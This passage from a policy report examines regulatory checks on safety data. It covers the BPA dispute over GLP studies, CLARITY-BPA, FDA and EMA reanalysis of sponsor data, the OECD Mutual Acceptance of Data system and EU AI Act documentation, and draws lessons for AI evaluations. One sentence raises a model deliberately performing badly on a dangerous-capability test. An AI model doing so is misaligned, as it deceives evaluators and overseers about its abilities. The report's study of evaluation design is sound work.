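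They made a similar complaint about a three-generation rat study led by Rochelle Tyl of RTI International, a contract research institute. According to *Qualichem In Vivo*, European regulators had used this study to choose a safe level for BPA. Rats of that strain respond to the estrogen in contraceptive pills only at 50 micrograms or more, over 100 times the dose a woman takes. Tyl's later mouse study did include a positive control, the natural hormone estradiol, but at 80 to 220 micrograms. The critics reasoned that if mice needed that much of a strong estrogen, they would not react to BPA below about 10 to 100 milligrams, more than 10,000 times what people take in.

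### The replies

Tyl, who directed the criticized studies, replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009) that Frederick vom Saal, one of the critics, had recommended the dose of diethylstilbestrol that failed as a control in the two mouse studies. That dose was supposed to enlarge the prostate, but no laboratory had replicated the effect. The control may therefore have failed because the earlier finding was wrong, rather than because the mice were insensitive.

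Tyl also defended the high dose of estradiol. The mice ate it in their food, and a swallowed hormone has less effect than an injected one. Preliminary tests had covered doses from 0.2 micrograms to 8 milligrams, and the uterus of young females was already heavier at a tenth of the concentration Tyl chose. Tyl picked the higher concentration because it produced the fullest range of effects. This only partly answers the criticism that the test was insensitive. By the critics' scaling, a test ten times as sensitive would still miss effects of BPA below about 1 to 10 milligrams.

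Tyl had a stronger argument about the size of the studies. Vom Saal's laboratory had reported enlarged prostates in mice after examining six or seven males per group. Tyl's mouse study had 28 animals of each sex in each group, over two generations, with six doses of BPA and two untreated groups. Quadrupling the number of animals halves the random error in a group's average. Some of the exploratory studies had also injected BPA or implanted it under the skin, whereas people swallow it. The gut and liver inactivate more than 95 percent of swallowed BPA before it reaches the general circulation.

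Five trade associations, among them the American Chemistry Council, defended GLP more broadly. Becker, Janus and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments*, agreed that GLP should not be the only criterion for choosing data. But they argued that it should carry weight, because an agency can obtain every record of a GLP study, audit the study and redo the calculations. Journal reviewers almost never see the raw data. This difference is the best argument for the regulators' preference, since an agency with 1,000 articles to consider cannot audit most of them.

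The critics answered in *Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2009) with an example from Tyl's own work. Tyl's article gave the age of the mice at examination as about 14 weeks. Tyl gave it as six months at a hearing in 2008 and as five months at another in 2009, confirming that the article was wrong. The age matters because the prostate grows as a mouse ages. The untreated males' prostates averaged more than 72 milligrams, compared with 46 milligrams in an earlier study at the same institute, and the critics suspected that technicians had weighed other tissue along with the gland. Tyl replied that the weights were within the range that other laboratories had published.

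Anyone with the GLP records should be able to establish a mouse's age in minutes, but the critics, unlike regulators, could not request them. Tyl (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, stressed that the study had gone through formal quality assurance and that all its summary data were online, but outsiders can't follow a single animal through summary data. The trade associations' argument for GLP is therefore much stronger for an agency that reads the records than for a reader who has to trust the article.

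Both sides also argued about whether funding explained the conflicting results. vom Saal and Myers (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, counted more than 200 government-funded animal studies that had found effects at low doses, whereas no industry-funded study had. *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards* (2011) calls it naive to attribute this difference to funding, because university scientists look for new mechanisms in small groups of animals, while companies run large standard tests to satisfy a regulator. The count is consistent with both explanations. Companies may choose tests that are unlikely to find harm, but small studies with many measurements also produce false positives, and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't.

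### CLARITY-BPA: two kinds of study on the same rats

The US government then funded a programme, CLARITY-BPA, that combined the two approaches. The FDA, the NTP and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) set it up. An FDA laboratory in Arkansas ran a large GLP study, the core study, and university scientists studied littermates of its rats, or tissue and blood from them. *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update* (Heindel, Newbold and colleagues, 2015) describes the design. A panel convened by NIEHS reviewed the university projects, and FDA scientists advised only on whether the laboratory had the room and staff for the projects.

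The design removed many of the usual explanations for conflicting results. All the rats came from one colony, lived in the same building and ate the same feed. The staff tested the feed, water, bedding and cages for stray BPA and plant estrogens. The laboratory bred the animals from 600 males and 600 females. Technicians dosed the mothers by tube from the sixth day of pregnancy and the pups from the day after birth, with 2.5, 25, 250, 2,500 or 25,000 micrograms of BPA. The lowest dose was about five times a high human intake. A control group received the same liquid without BPA, and two positive-control groups received ethinyl estradiol, the estrogen in contraceptive pills, at 0.05 or 0.5 micrograms.

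In one arm of the core study, dosing stopped when the pups were 21 days old, to show whether early exposure alone does lasting damage. In the other arm, dosing continued until the scientists killed the animals at one or two years. Each two-year BPA group had 46 to 50 animals of each sex, and each one-year group had 20 to 26. No group contained more than one male and one female per litter, because siblings are alike and would have made chance differences look like effects of BPA.

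The National Toxicology Program's *NTP Research Report on the CLARITY-BPA Core Study* (2018), which covers the GLP part, reports that the positive control, ethinyl estradiol, worked at least at its higher dose of 0.5 micrograms. More than 90 percent of the females given that dose had abnormal cycles at 16 weeks, and at two years they had mammary cancer more often than the controls. BPA produced few consistent effects. The scientists thought some changes in the female reproductive tract and the male pituitary gland at 25,000 micrograms might be due to BPA, but found no clear pattern at lower doses.

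At two years, 22 percent of the females that had received the lowest dose of BPA until day 21 had mammary cancer, compared with 6 percent of the controls (about 11 rats and 3 rats). The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016). The scientists doubted that BPA was the cause because the rate did not rise with the dose, rats dosed continuously showed no increase, and the rats whose dosing stopped at day 21 had no related non-cancerous changes.

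Chance could reasonably explain this result. Five doses and two dosing schedules gave ten comparisons for this type of tumour alone. If BPA had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would look this striking about 15 percent of the time.

The university groups mostly examined younger animals and measured things that guideline studies leave out. The National Toxicology Program's *NTP Research Report on the Consortium Linking Academic and Regulatory Insights* (2021) collects their published findings:

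| Organ | What the university groups reported |
|---|---|
| Brain | Changes in gene activity across the whole range of doses, no change in anxiety, and some loss of spatial learning in females at 2,500 micrograms |
| Heart | More frequent and more severe muscle damage in females at three weeks |
| Immune system | 45 of 1,160 measurements differed from the controls, with no likely effect on immunity |
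| Mammary gland | Larger changes at low doses than at high ones |
| Ovary | Fewer egg follicles at three weeks, at 2.5 and 250 micrograms |
| Prostate | No cancer from BPA alone, but more cancer after later treatment with estrogen, most of all at 2.5 micrograms |
| Urethra | A smaller urethra in newborns at low doses but not at high ones |
| Testis | Little or no effect from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms |
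| Thyroid | No effect, but the positive control also did little in the brain |
| Uterus | No clear effect on any single measurement, but changes at 25 and 250 micrograms in a combined analysis |

These findings are mixed. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would make about 58 of the 1,160 immune measurements differ from the controls, so the 45 that did are no sign of harm. The thyroid group found its negative result hard to interpret, because a drug known to suppress the thyroid had lowered thyroid hormone as expected but barely changed the brain. However, the mammary gland, prostate and urethra groups all reported their largest or only effects at low doses, which the core study's authors would consider a reason for doubt.

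### Why the experiment didn't end the argument

In most poisonings, a larger dose does more harm. The core study therefore discounted effects that appeared at one low dose and vanished at higher ones. Many hormone researchers expect this pattern, because a tissue may respond to a small amount of a hormone and shut the response down when there is more. The mammary gland group concluded that its results agreed with the raised cancer rate at the lowest dose. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the same 11 tumours are noise or confirm a low-dose effect, and their disagreement doesn't depend on how well anyone kept the records.

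The two sides also disagreed about what counts as harm. A change in gene activity in a newborn rat's brain may or may not lead to illness later. Tyl had argued in 2009 that exploratory studies seldom follow such early changes to see whether the animal becomes ill. The core study followed animals for two years, but it examined them for the standard kinds of damage and might have missed subtler problems with learning or fertility.

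The CLARITY-BPA comparison also changed several things at once, because the university groups differed from the core study in what they measured, the ages of the animals and the statistics they used. All the rats lived and received their doses under GLP conditions, so the programme did not compare GLP with non-GLP work. It can show that standard measurements overlook some biological changes, but not whether record-keeping affects how likely a study is to be right.

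An abstract on an NIEHS page, written while the university studies were coming out, said that the NTP would analyse both kinds of data together to resolve the uncertainties. The 2021 report instead sets the findings side by side without attempting to integrate or interpret them. A separate paper, *Data integration, analysis and interpretation* (2020), analysed eight of the university studies together, and several others remained unpublished in 2021. NIEHS (2021) announced the report by saying that current regulatory studies may not detect all potential health hazards. The FDA scientists who ran the core study had already concluded that its data "do not suggest a plausible hazard" at the lower doses.

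The results for every animal in the core study are online, which has allowed outsiders to examine it closely. In *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights*, Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer (2025) re-examined the changes that the FDA scientists had thought might be real, and concluded that BPA had no adverse effect even at 25,000 micrograms. Two of the three work for the consulting firm Exponent and the third for Covestro, a plastics manufacturer.

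Some of their points are persuasive regardless of who pays them. In the stop-dose arm, for example, the ovaries of females on the highest dose averaged 136 milligrams at one year, significantly less than the 157 in controls. But control ovaries in the continuous arm averaged only 140 milligrams, so the difference may be due more to unusually heavy ovaries in the stop-dose controls than to BPA. However, the highest dose also increased ovarian cysts, as ethinyl estradiol did, and the three accepted that BPA's weak estrogenic activity might be responsible. They still called the cysts harmless, partly because such cysts are common in ageing rats.

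EFSA took the opposite approach. Its *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023) appraised animal studies of BPA for internal validity (whether the design and conduct support the conclusion) and external validity (whether the conclusion applies to people). It set a tolerable daily intake of 0.2 nanograms. The EPA's 1988 reference dose is 50 micrograms, 250,000 times as much. In December 2024 the EU banned BPA from most materials that touch food, while regulators in North America, Australia and Asia continued to regard ordinary exposure as safe. In *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024) were still calling for agreed criteria for the studies used to set such limits.

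Test guidelines improve, but slowly. Tyl described how a new measurement gets into a guideline. A university group usually discovers it, several laboratories try it on coded samples of known chemicals, and officials then publish a draft for comment. *Evaluating endocrine disrupting chemicals* (2023) searched the CLARITY-BPA studies and related work for measurements that might be worth adding. Congress called for new tests for hormone-like chemicals in 1996, but the EPA didn't announce its first set until 2009. If evaluations of AI models improved at that speed, they would always test for the abilities of models that were no longer in use.

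### Recalculating the sponsor's results

Regulators don't have to choose between trusting a report and repeating the study, because they can also reanalyse the sponsor's data.

Companies seeking approval for a new drug send the FDA results for each patient in a standard electronic format, along with their own analysis. As a routine part of the review, the agency's statisticians repeat the main calculations, try other assumptions and look at groups of patients that the company may not have reported separately. For instance, they can check whether the drug still appears to work after they exclude data from one suspicious clinic or count patients who dropped out as failures. The FDA also requires standard electronic data on individual animals from common types of toxicity study. The reanalysis has no separate price because it is part of the general cost of review, which companies help to pay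 through fees.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has relied much more on the company's own analysis. According to its *Information about the raw data proof-of-concept pilot for industry* (2022), the agency's main scientific committee assesses trials mostly from summaries and study reports, in a format that does not allow further analysis. Applications do not systematically include the underlying data, though the company must supply them if the committee demands them. An EMA assessor who wants to know how excluding one clinic would change the results would therefore often have to ask the company to do the calculation.

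In September 2022 the European Medicines Agency began a pilot in which companies volunteered data on individual patients. The pilot covered five applications by December 2023, according to the agency's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* (2024), and ten by June 2025. In a survey, 83 percent of participants saw some benefit for the assessment. Assessors could answer some questions themselves instead of sending them to the company, and the analysis helped most with complicated applications and with drugs whose benefits only narrowly exceeded their risks. Among those who had used the data to choose clinics for inspection, 93 percent saw a benefit.

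The survey measured opinions, and the companies had volunteered, so it can't show how often a recalculation would change a decision or expose an error. It did show that a shortage of statisticians and programmers at the European agencies was a practical obstacle. A proposed EU law would make companies include the data with every new application. The European Medicines Agency's *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025) gives the law's expected start as 2028 or later.

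Recalculation costs less than a new trial, and the FDA's case against Synchron shows that it can even expose fraud. But the regulator still relies on data from a test that the sponsor designed, so recalculation can't reveal a side effect if the trial was too short for it to appear.

### Tests that regulators run or order

In *Independent Clinical Trials to Test Drugs* (2012), the law professor Rodwin therefore revives the proposal to take drug trials away from the companies. Senator Nelson and others had pressed for this decades earlier, and in most versions the company would still pay for the trials. Rodwin thinks tighter supervision and more disclosure help against fraud but can't remove the bias that comes from letting the seller decide what to test and how. No major drug regulator has adopted the proposal as its normal system, but governments do run or commission some tests, in three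 quite different ways.

The National Toxicology Program (NTP), founded in 1978, tests substances that worry health agencies or the public, whether or not anyone is seeking approval for them. It can choose the doses and the design without a sponsor. But its long-term studies are slow and expensive, so it can test only a small share of the chemicals on the market. By 2018, the series in which it publishes most of these studies had about 600 reports. Its studies of mobile-phone radiation, completed that year, cost $30 million and took more than ten years.

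A government test can also use an insensitive method. Long before CLARITY-BPA, the NTP gave rats and mice BPA in their food for two years and found no convincing evidence that it caused cancer. The lowest dose was about 50,000 micrograms, twice the highest in the later core study, and the animals were not exposed before birth. The NTP had no commercial interest in the result, but its experiment could not have shown what small doses do in early life.

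European *official medicines control laboratories* do a narrower job much more often. These public laboratories test the medicines themselves, not their effects on patients. They buy or collect samples and check that each contains the right substance at the right strength, without harmful impurities. For most vaccines and medicines made from blood, a laboratory checks every batch before the manufacturer may sell it in the EU. The laboratories test only a sample of other medicines, including a few dozen a year that the EU has approved centrally. An AI regulator could similarly send test questions to a model through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers with those of the version the developer evaluated.

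The EU can also order a test to settle a dispute about a particular food product or pesticide. Regulation (EU) 2019/1381, which created EFSA's register of company studies, lets the European Commission ask EFSA to commission a *verification study* in exceptional circumstances, when there is serious controversy or the results conflict. The EU pays, and the study may be broader than the evidence it is meant to verify. The company must still prove that its product is safe. The drafters seem to have had disputes like the one over BPA in mind, but CLARITY-BPA shows that such a study can take a long time and may settle little. Because the regulation makes this power a last resort, companies can't expect a verification study the way a vaccine maker expects a batch test.

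### Which check finds which fault

AI evaluations are cheap to repeat, but a rerun can't resolve every doubt about them. Suppose an outsider repeats the hypothetical hacking test, in which the model succeeded in 12 of 200 attempts, and gets 20 successes. Even if both tests were honest and identical, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. With 2,000 attempts in each test, a difference between 120 and 200 successes would be very hard to attribute to chance. The outsider would then know that something differed between the tests, but not whether the developer had invented results, left some out or used other settings.

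Two results can also agree and both be misleading. If the developer gave the model only ten minutes per attempt, an outsider who copies the test exactly will also get about 6 percent, even if the model would succeed a quarter of the time with an hour. Measurements of BPA in people are a real example of this problem. The body converts most BPA into other forms before it reaches the urine, and many laboratories measure these forms indirectly, by first turning them back into BPA. *Determining EDC exposure* (2026) describes earlier evidence that this method becomes less accurate as the amount of BPA rises, and so understates how much some people take in. In the paper's own study, two independent laboratories analysed identical samples and found that the accuracy of indirect methods varied considerably from chemical to chemical. Repeating an indirect measurement would only repeat its error, so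 a direct method was needed to reveal it.

The most useful idea in the BPA dispute for AI testers may be the positive control. Before trusting a test that finds no dangerous ability, such as hacking, a developer could run the test on a model known to have the ability, or on a copy of the new model trained to have it. If the test fails to detect the ability in that model, a low score for the new model is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. The evaluation record should include the control's result, so that an auditor with no expertise in hacking can see whether the test works. Even a test that passes this check could miss the ability in a model that deliberately performs badly, because the trained copy may try its best when the original does not.

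| Fault | Study audit | Reanalysis | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented data | Often finds it, if the auditor has an independent record such as a server log | Sometimes, if values repeat or vary too little | May give a different result, but can't show why |
| Omitted runs | Only if the auditor starts from logs or a master schedule, not from the report | Rarely, since the runs are missing from the data | May show that the published score was lucky, but not that anyone hid runs |
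| Wrong calculation | Sometimes, by comparing the report with the raw data | Yes, if the data are complete | Only if the tester also replaces the faulty calculation |
| Insensitive method | Only if the records include a failed positive control | Sometimes, if the data show a failed positive control or too few attempts | Not with the same method, but often with a better one |
| Unrepresentative conditions | Shows what the conditions were, but someone must compare them with real use | Rarely, unless the data cover several conditions | Yes, if the tester changes the conditions to match real use |

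## How countries accept each other's chemical safety data

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide in Europe, North America and Asia has to satisfy regulators in all three places. One full set of safety tests costs about EUR 21.5 million. If each regulator insisted on its own methods, the company would have to pay to repeat many of the tests, and laboratories would use more animals. The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system is meant to prevent this. A country in the system must accept a safety study from another member country if the laboratory used agreed methods and followed GLP. Its regulator may therefore rely on a laboratory that only foreign officials have visited.

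OECD members began working together on chemicals in 1971, one hazardous substance at a time, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. In 1973 they agreed to restrict PCBs, the chemicals that Monsanto had hired IBT to test. But thousands of new chemical products were reaching the market every year, far too many to handle individually, so the members turned to common testing methods.

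### The three acts behind the system

The OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data* explains that decisions by the OECD's governing Council legally bind every member that does not abstain, while recommendations only create a strong expectation that members will follow them. Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) is based on three Council acts, which OECD (1998) reprints in full.

The Council adopted the first act on 12 May 1981. Its binding part requires each member to accept data from tests done in another member country "for purposes of assessment" and for other uses that protect people and the environment. This duty covers only tests that follow both the OECD Test Guidelines and the OECD Principles of GLP. The act merely recommends that members use these guidelines and principles in their own testing, so a country may let its laboratories work differently, but other members then have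 no duty to accept the results.

A laboratory that keeps perfect records of a test it invented has complied with GLP, but the guarantee does not cover its results. An expert group that the OECD set up in 1978 developed the GLP principles. The United States led the group, which started from the rules that the FDA had published in 1976.

Under the 1981 act, a regulator in Canada could read in a report that an Italian laboratory had followed GLP, but had no easy way to check. The Council's second act, of 2 October 1989, addressed this by requiring members whose laboratories do such testing to run a national programme of inspections and study audits, and to name a monitoring authority to carry it out. They must also require a laboratory's management to declare that a study followed GLP. If a country does all this and tells the other members how its programme works, they must recognise its assurance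 that a study complied. The Government of Canada notes that the 1989 act also narrowed the original duty to accept data, which now applied only to data from countries with a monitoring authority.

The third act, of 26 November 1997, let countries outside the OECD join. A country first becomes a provisional adherent. It must then accept data from the others, but they do not yet have to accept data from its laboratories, as JD Supra's *China in Talks to Join the OECD System* explains. In the meantime, the OECD may arrange technical help and invite the country's experts to its meetings. Experts from three OECD governments later visit and evaluate the country's monitoring programme. If they approve the programme and the Council invites the country to join fully, it gains the same rights and duties as a member in this part of the OECD's work, and pays part of the cost. Either side can end the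 arrangement with a year's notice.

This sequence gives a country that is joining a reason to finish the process, because it accepts foreign data immediately but its own laboratories don't benefit until its inspectors have passed.

### Countries share the data, not the decision

Suppose a laboratory in India runs a two-year rat study of a pesticide for a Japanese company, which then applies for approval in the United States, Brazil and the EU. All three must accept the study as evidence, but none has to conclude that the pesticide is safe. American and Brazilian officials might disagree about whether a change in the rats' livers is harmful. European officials might refuse approval because the pesticide kills bees. A regulator can also accept every study a company submits and still decide that together they leave an important question open.

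The OECD states that all countries have the right to set their own levels of environmental protection. Countries use this right. For example, regulators made opposite decisions on bisphenol A (BPA) after they all had access to the same large GLP study.

The duty to accept data is also a minimum, as the 1997 act recognises that countries may use data from other valid methods. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *MHRA May Review Non-OECD Non-Clinical Data in Individual Trial Applications* reported that the UK's medicines regulator may consider animal and laboratory studies from outside the OECD framework when it decides whether a human trial can start. Its decision would depend on who would take part and how the trial would work. The regulator still expects most applications to rely on OECD data.

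Countries that trust the same data can also share some of the work of assessing it. OECD governments divided up the work on industrial chemicals made or imported in large quantities and wrote initial assessments of about 1,200 of them. They also agreed on a common format for pesticide reviews. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) reports that a full review takes a government almost two person-years, and that starting from another country's review can save about half of that time. Officials can still reach a different conclusion from the other country's.

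The Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system covers only non-clinical studies. Regulators rejected tests on volunteers by two Indian firms, GVK and Synchron. India belongs to the system, but MAD did not require other countries to accept those tests.

### How inspectors check one another

Every ten years, inspectors from other OECD countries visit and evaluate each national monitoring programme. They do not assess the safety of any product. The team reports to the OECD's Working Party on GLP, where the countries discuss the results and agree on conclusions and recommendations. All the monitoring authorities then receive the final report. The OECD says the visits are meant to give regulators more confidence that other countries' inspectors report accurately and completely on how laboratories conduct their studies.

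The evaluators have good reason to be strict, because their own governments will have to accept the data. They may also have a reason to be lenient, since inspectors from the country they are judging may one day judge theirs.

Authorities also share information between evaluations. The OECD's *Revised Guides for Compliance Monitoring Procedures for Good Laboratory Practice* (1995) includes guidance on preparing annual overviews of the laboratories that each authority has inspected. Under the 1989 act, a country with "good reason" may also ask another for information about a particular laboratory or study. For example, if an American reviewer found that two groups of rats in a German study had suspiciously similar weights, the United States could ask Germany about the laboratory instead of sending inspectors.

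The OECD also encourages companies to report any country that rejects a study made under the system. Companies can use a password-protected website to describe differences in how countries apply the GLP principles, and the Working Party considers these complaints and suggests what to do. The OECD relies heavily on peer pressure to make governments keep their promises. Companies will complain when a regulator wrongly rejects their study but have no reason to when it wrongly accepts one, so detecting wrongly accepted studies depends on a suspicious reviewer, an inspector or an insider.

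### Who belongs, and where China stands

Membership of the OECD does not by itself guarantee that other countries will accept a laboratory's data. The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes* lists the position of each country, which in November 2025 was as follows:

| Position | Countries | Must it accept others' data? | Must others accept its data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD member that has passed evaluation (31) | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Korea, Mexico, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes |
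| Full adherent outside the OECD (7) | Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa, Thailand | Yes | Yes, with limits for Argentina |
| OECD member that has not passed evaluation (7) | Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg | Yes | No |

A country may also take part for only some products. Argentina's full adherence covers only industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants), so other countries need not accept an Argentine animal study of a new drug. Mexico's monitoring programme does not list human medicines either.

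China is not on the list, so other countries have no duty under MAD to accept studies from Chinese laboratories. This is a large gap, since the OECD says its members' share of world chemical production is falling as countries such as China, India and Brazil expand. India and Brazil have joined MAD. China discussed joining years ago, when the OECD had 34 members rather than 38. The OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) mentions talks with several countries about provisional adherence but does not name them. ChemLinked's *China Pesticide Registration* reported from a 2017 conference that China would stop accepting foreign GLP data on pesticides unilaterally. Companies that sell pesticides in China may therefore have to repeat tests that 45 other countries would accept.

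Chinese laboratories can still sell their studies abroad, but foreign regulators have to check each laboratory themselves, as the FDA did when it sent inspectors to Suzhou.

### How EFSA handles foreign and doubtful studies

EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, accepts a GLP study if the laboratory is in an OECD or MAD country and complies with GLP. It tells applicants to check with the national monitoring authority, because a laboratory may be approved for some kinds of work and not others. For example, a laboratory approved to measure pesticide residues may not be approved for cancer studies on rats.

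EFSA may also accept a study from a country outside MAD under certain conditions, for example if an EU monitoring authority has inspected the laboratory and found it compliant with GLP for that kind of work. The disadvantage is that European inspectors have to travel to each of these laboratories, whereas one evaluation of a national programme may cover dozens of laboratories.

When EFSA wants to verify a study, it asks a monitoring authority to audit it. Some requests follow a specific concern about GLP. Others are part of an annual audit programme, which is valuable because it can include studies that nobody suspects. EFSA also has a working group that advises on GLP problems, and it has paid for a checklist to help staff verify the GLP studies in an application. Staff can use a checklist to find a missing declaration or a laboratory that was not approved for the work, but only an audit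 can show whether the report matches the raw data.

### What the system saves

The OECD's 2019 study estimates that its work on chemical safety saves governments and companies about EUR 309 million a year after costs. Two-thirds of the savings come from pesticides. The study takes 11 new pesticides a year, each with tests costing EUR 21.5 million, so testing all of them once costs EUR 236.5 million. It assumes that companies sell each one in 3.5 regions on average. Without MAD, regulators in the other 2.5 regions would each reject 35 percent of the tests and make the company repeat them:

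2.5 × 0.35 × EUR 236.5 million ≈ EUR 207 million

The 35 percent is the weakest number in the calculation. Like the 35 percent for biocides and the 30 percent for industrial chemicals, it comes from a survey of companies. Nobody can observe how often regulators would reject foreign tests without MAD, and the companies that answered benefit from the system. The OECD considers the rates conservative because they imply that regulators would still accept 65 to 70 percent of tests done by foreign methods. That argument is reasonable, but the rates are still estimates. Without the OECD, countries might also have made bilateral agreements, or companies might have designed each test to satisfy the strictest regulator.

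Halving the repeat rates changes the estimate as follows, in millions of euros a year:

| | OECD estimate | With half the repeat rates |
|---|---|---|
| New pesticides | 206.9 | 103.5 |
| New biocides | 61.3 | 30.6 |
| New industrial chemicals | 44.7 | 25.8 |
| Existing industrial chemicals | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Common formats for pesticide applications and reviews | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Cost of the programme | −8.4 | −8.4 |
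| Net saving | 309.5 | 156.1 |

The net saving falls by about half, but the gross savings are still almost 20 times the cost. The pesticide savings alone would cover the cost if regulators had rejected only 1.4 percent of foreign tests. MAD therefore clearly saves money, though the exact amount is very uncertain.

The calculation is also sensitive to the number of regions. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* reports that estimated net savings grew by 75 percent between the OECD's 2010 and 2019 studies, partly because biocides were counted for the first time. The pesticide savings rose from about EUR 156 million to EUR 207 million, but most of that increase may come from a survey answer that put the number of regions at 3.5. With three regions, the newer figure would have been only EUR 166 million.

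The EUR 8.4 million covers the OECD's staff and what countries spend preparing for and attending meetings. It excludes the cost of national inspectors and what laboratories spend on GLP. Leaving these out is defensible if countries would have inspected their laboratories anyway, as the United States did before MAD existed. But a country that built a monitoring programme mainly to join should count that programme as a cost.

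Other omissions make the estimate too low. It does not count repeat tests of new drugs, which may be expensive, or inspections that governments no longer have to make abroad. It also assigns no monetary value to the animals spared by the OECD's work, which the study estimates at about 32,700 a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone. Part of this reduction comes from computer models that predict a chemical's effects from its structure. Halving the assumed repeat rate would still give a figure of about 21,800.

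The OECD's savings calculation contains a small error. Officials said using another country's pesticide review saves 52 percent of the work, but the formula treats 52 percent as the work that remains. Correcting this would add about EUR 0.2 million to the estimated savings. Anyone can find the error because the OECD published its inputs as well as the total.

### Slow agreement on new tests

MAD guarantees acceptance only for tests with an OECD guideline, and many countries have to agree on each guideline. OECD (2026) lists a working party of national co-ordinators for the guidelines, separate from the one for GLP. Scientists may know for years that a test misses something before officials agree on a better one. Many thought, for example, that the standard tests missed the effects of BPA. The GLP principles have also changed slowly. The Council adopted them in 1981 and first revised them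 in 1997.

The delay also affects which tests companies choose. Suppose a new test would detect damage to the developing brain that the standard test misses. If a company uses the new test, it may find such damage, and some countries may refuse the result. The company therefore has strong commercial reasons to use the older test until the OECD adopts the new one.

In the system's defence, a method that works in one laboratory may fail in another, and a country can hardly promise to accept results from a method its own scientists have not examined. The OECD says it reviews and updates the guidelines continuously. Between 2008 and its 2019 study, it published around 45 new guidelines and revised or corrected 51, about nine changes a year. A regulator worried about brain damage may ask for the new test before a guideline exists, though other countries will not have to accept the results. The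 guarantee can therefore delay wider use of a better test, but it does not prevent any country from using it.

### Uneven inspection

The national programmes differ a great deal. In Britain, the medicines regulator monitors laboratories for every kind of product, while Japan divides the work among four offices. In Australia, Canada and South Africa, the monitoring authority is a body that accredits laboratories, not one that approves drugs or pesticides. Most countries give laboratories a certificate of compliance, but the two US authorities, the FDA and the EPA, do not. These differences make it hard for a regulator to know how thoroughly another country checked a particular laboratory, though they don't show that any programme is bad.

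A sponsor can usually choose where to test. If one country's inspectors rarely audit studies or always announce their visits, a careless laboratory there could charge less than competitors elsewhere, and every other country would still have to accept its work. The national authority might also be reluctant to embarrass a laboratory that brings in foreign business.

The main defence is an evaluation by foreign evaluators every ten years, so if a programme began to deteriorate at a random time, they would arrive about five years later on average and almost ten at worst. That cycle would be far too slow for AI testing. The evaluators can see whether national inspectors follow the agreed procedures, but they can't tell how many frauds those inspectors have missed unless they already know of some. Former employees and campaigners, not the German authorities, made public the allegations against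 LPT, the contract laboratory near Hamburg.

Still, separate national systems would not make inspection more consistent. Each regulator would have to inspect laboratories all over the world or accept foreign studies without knowing whether anyone had inspected the laboratory. Under MAD, even a weak programme must eventually be evaluated by foreign inspectors, and the seven OECD members without a successful evaluation cannot require other countries to accept their data. The OECD's *‘Outsourcing' of Inspection Functions by Glp Compliance Monitoring Authorities* also discourages authorities from handing inspections to outside contractors, describing this as an interim solution that should be the exception, mainly for new programmes.

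### One country's failure becomes everyone's

If inspectors in one country overlook false data, the other 44 countries in the Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system have to accept the study unless someone raises a doubt. Before MAD, some of them would have demanded another test. Companies save EUR 207 million on pesticides by not repeating tests, but this also removes a check on false data, because some of the repeat tests might have contradicted the first.

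It is less clear how much protection has been lost. The sponsor would also have paid for the second test, and could have hired the same laboratory. Regulators would also have demanded repeats because their rules on doses or group sizes differed, not because they distrusted the first result. Those repeats would have covered many sound studies and missed many false ones. A regulator that wants to catch fraud would do far better to audit the suspicious studies and repeat only those that remain in doubt.

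Sharing a study also puts it in front of more reviewers. If scientists in five countries read the same report, any of them may notice the strange body weights and ask the monitoring authority for an explanation. But each may skip the check, assuming that the other four have done it. EFSA's annual audits reduce that risk because they don't depend on a complaint.

Responding to the failure of a country's monitoring programme is harder than responding to the failure of a laboratory. A non-member's adherence ends only after a year's notice, and regulators would still have to decide what to do about the studies they had already accepted. A regulator that discovered the problem in 2026 might have approved products based on that country's data since 2016. It would need to know which approvals depended on those studies, and the FDA could not find that information in its own files when it investigated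 the drugs tested by Cetero.

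## What AI laws let regulators see and test

The EU's AI Act lets officials test a developer's model more freely than the FDA normally tests a drug, but gives them less access to the records of tests the developer has already run. The Act's strictest duties cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the European market. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. American law demands much less. A few states have passed laws on the most advanced models, and Congress was still debating federal rules in late 2026.

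### What developers must record in the EU

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts some open-source models from this duty, but not those with systemic risk. Developers must give the documentation to the AI Office (the Commission's department for AI) or a national authority on request. For the most capable models, the documentation must describe the criteria and metrics of each evaluation and how the developer looked for limitations, according to the copy of the Act's annex published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Developers of these models must also document *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, according to the institute's *Article 55*.

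Such documentation is closer to a study's final report than to its raw data. In the hypothetical hacking test, the developer could accurately describe its method and report 12 successes in 200 attempts without keeping any transcripts.

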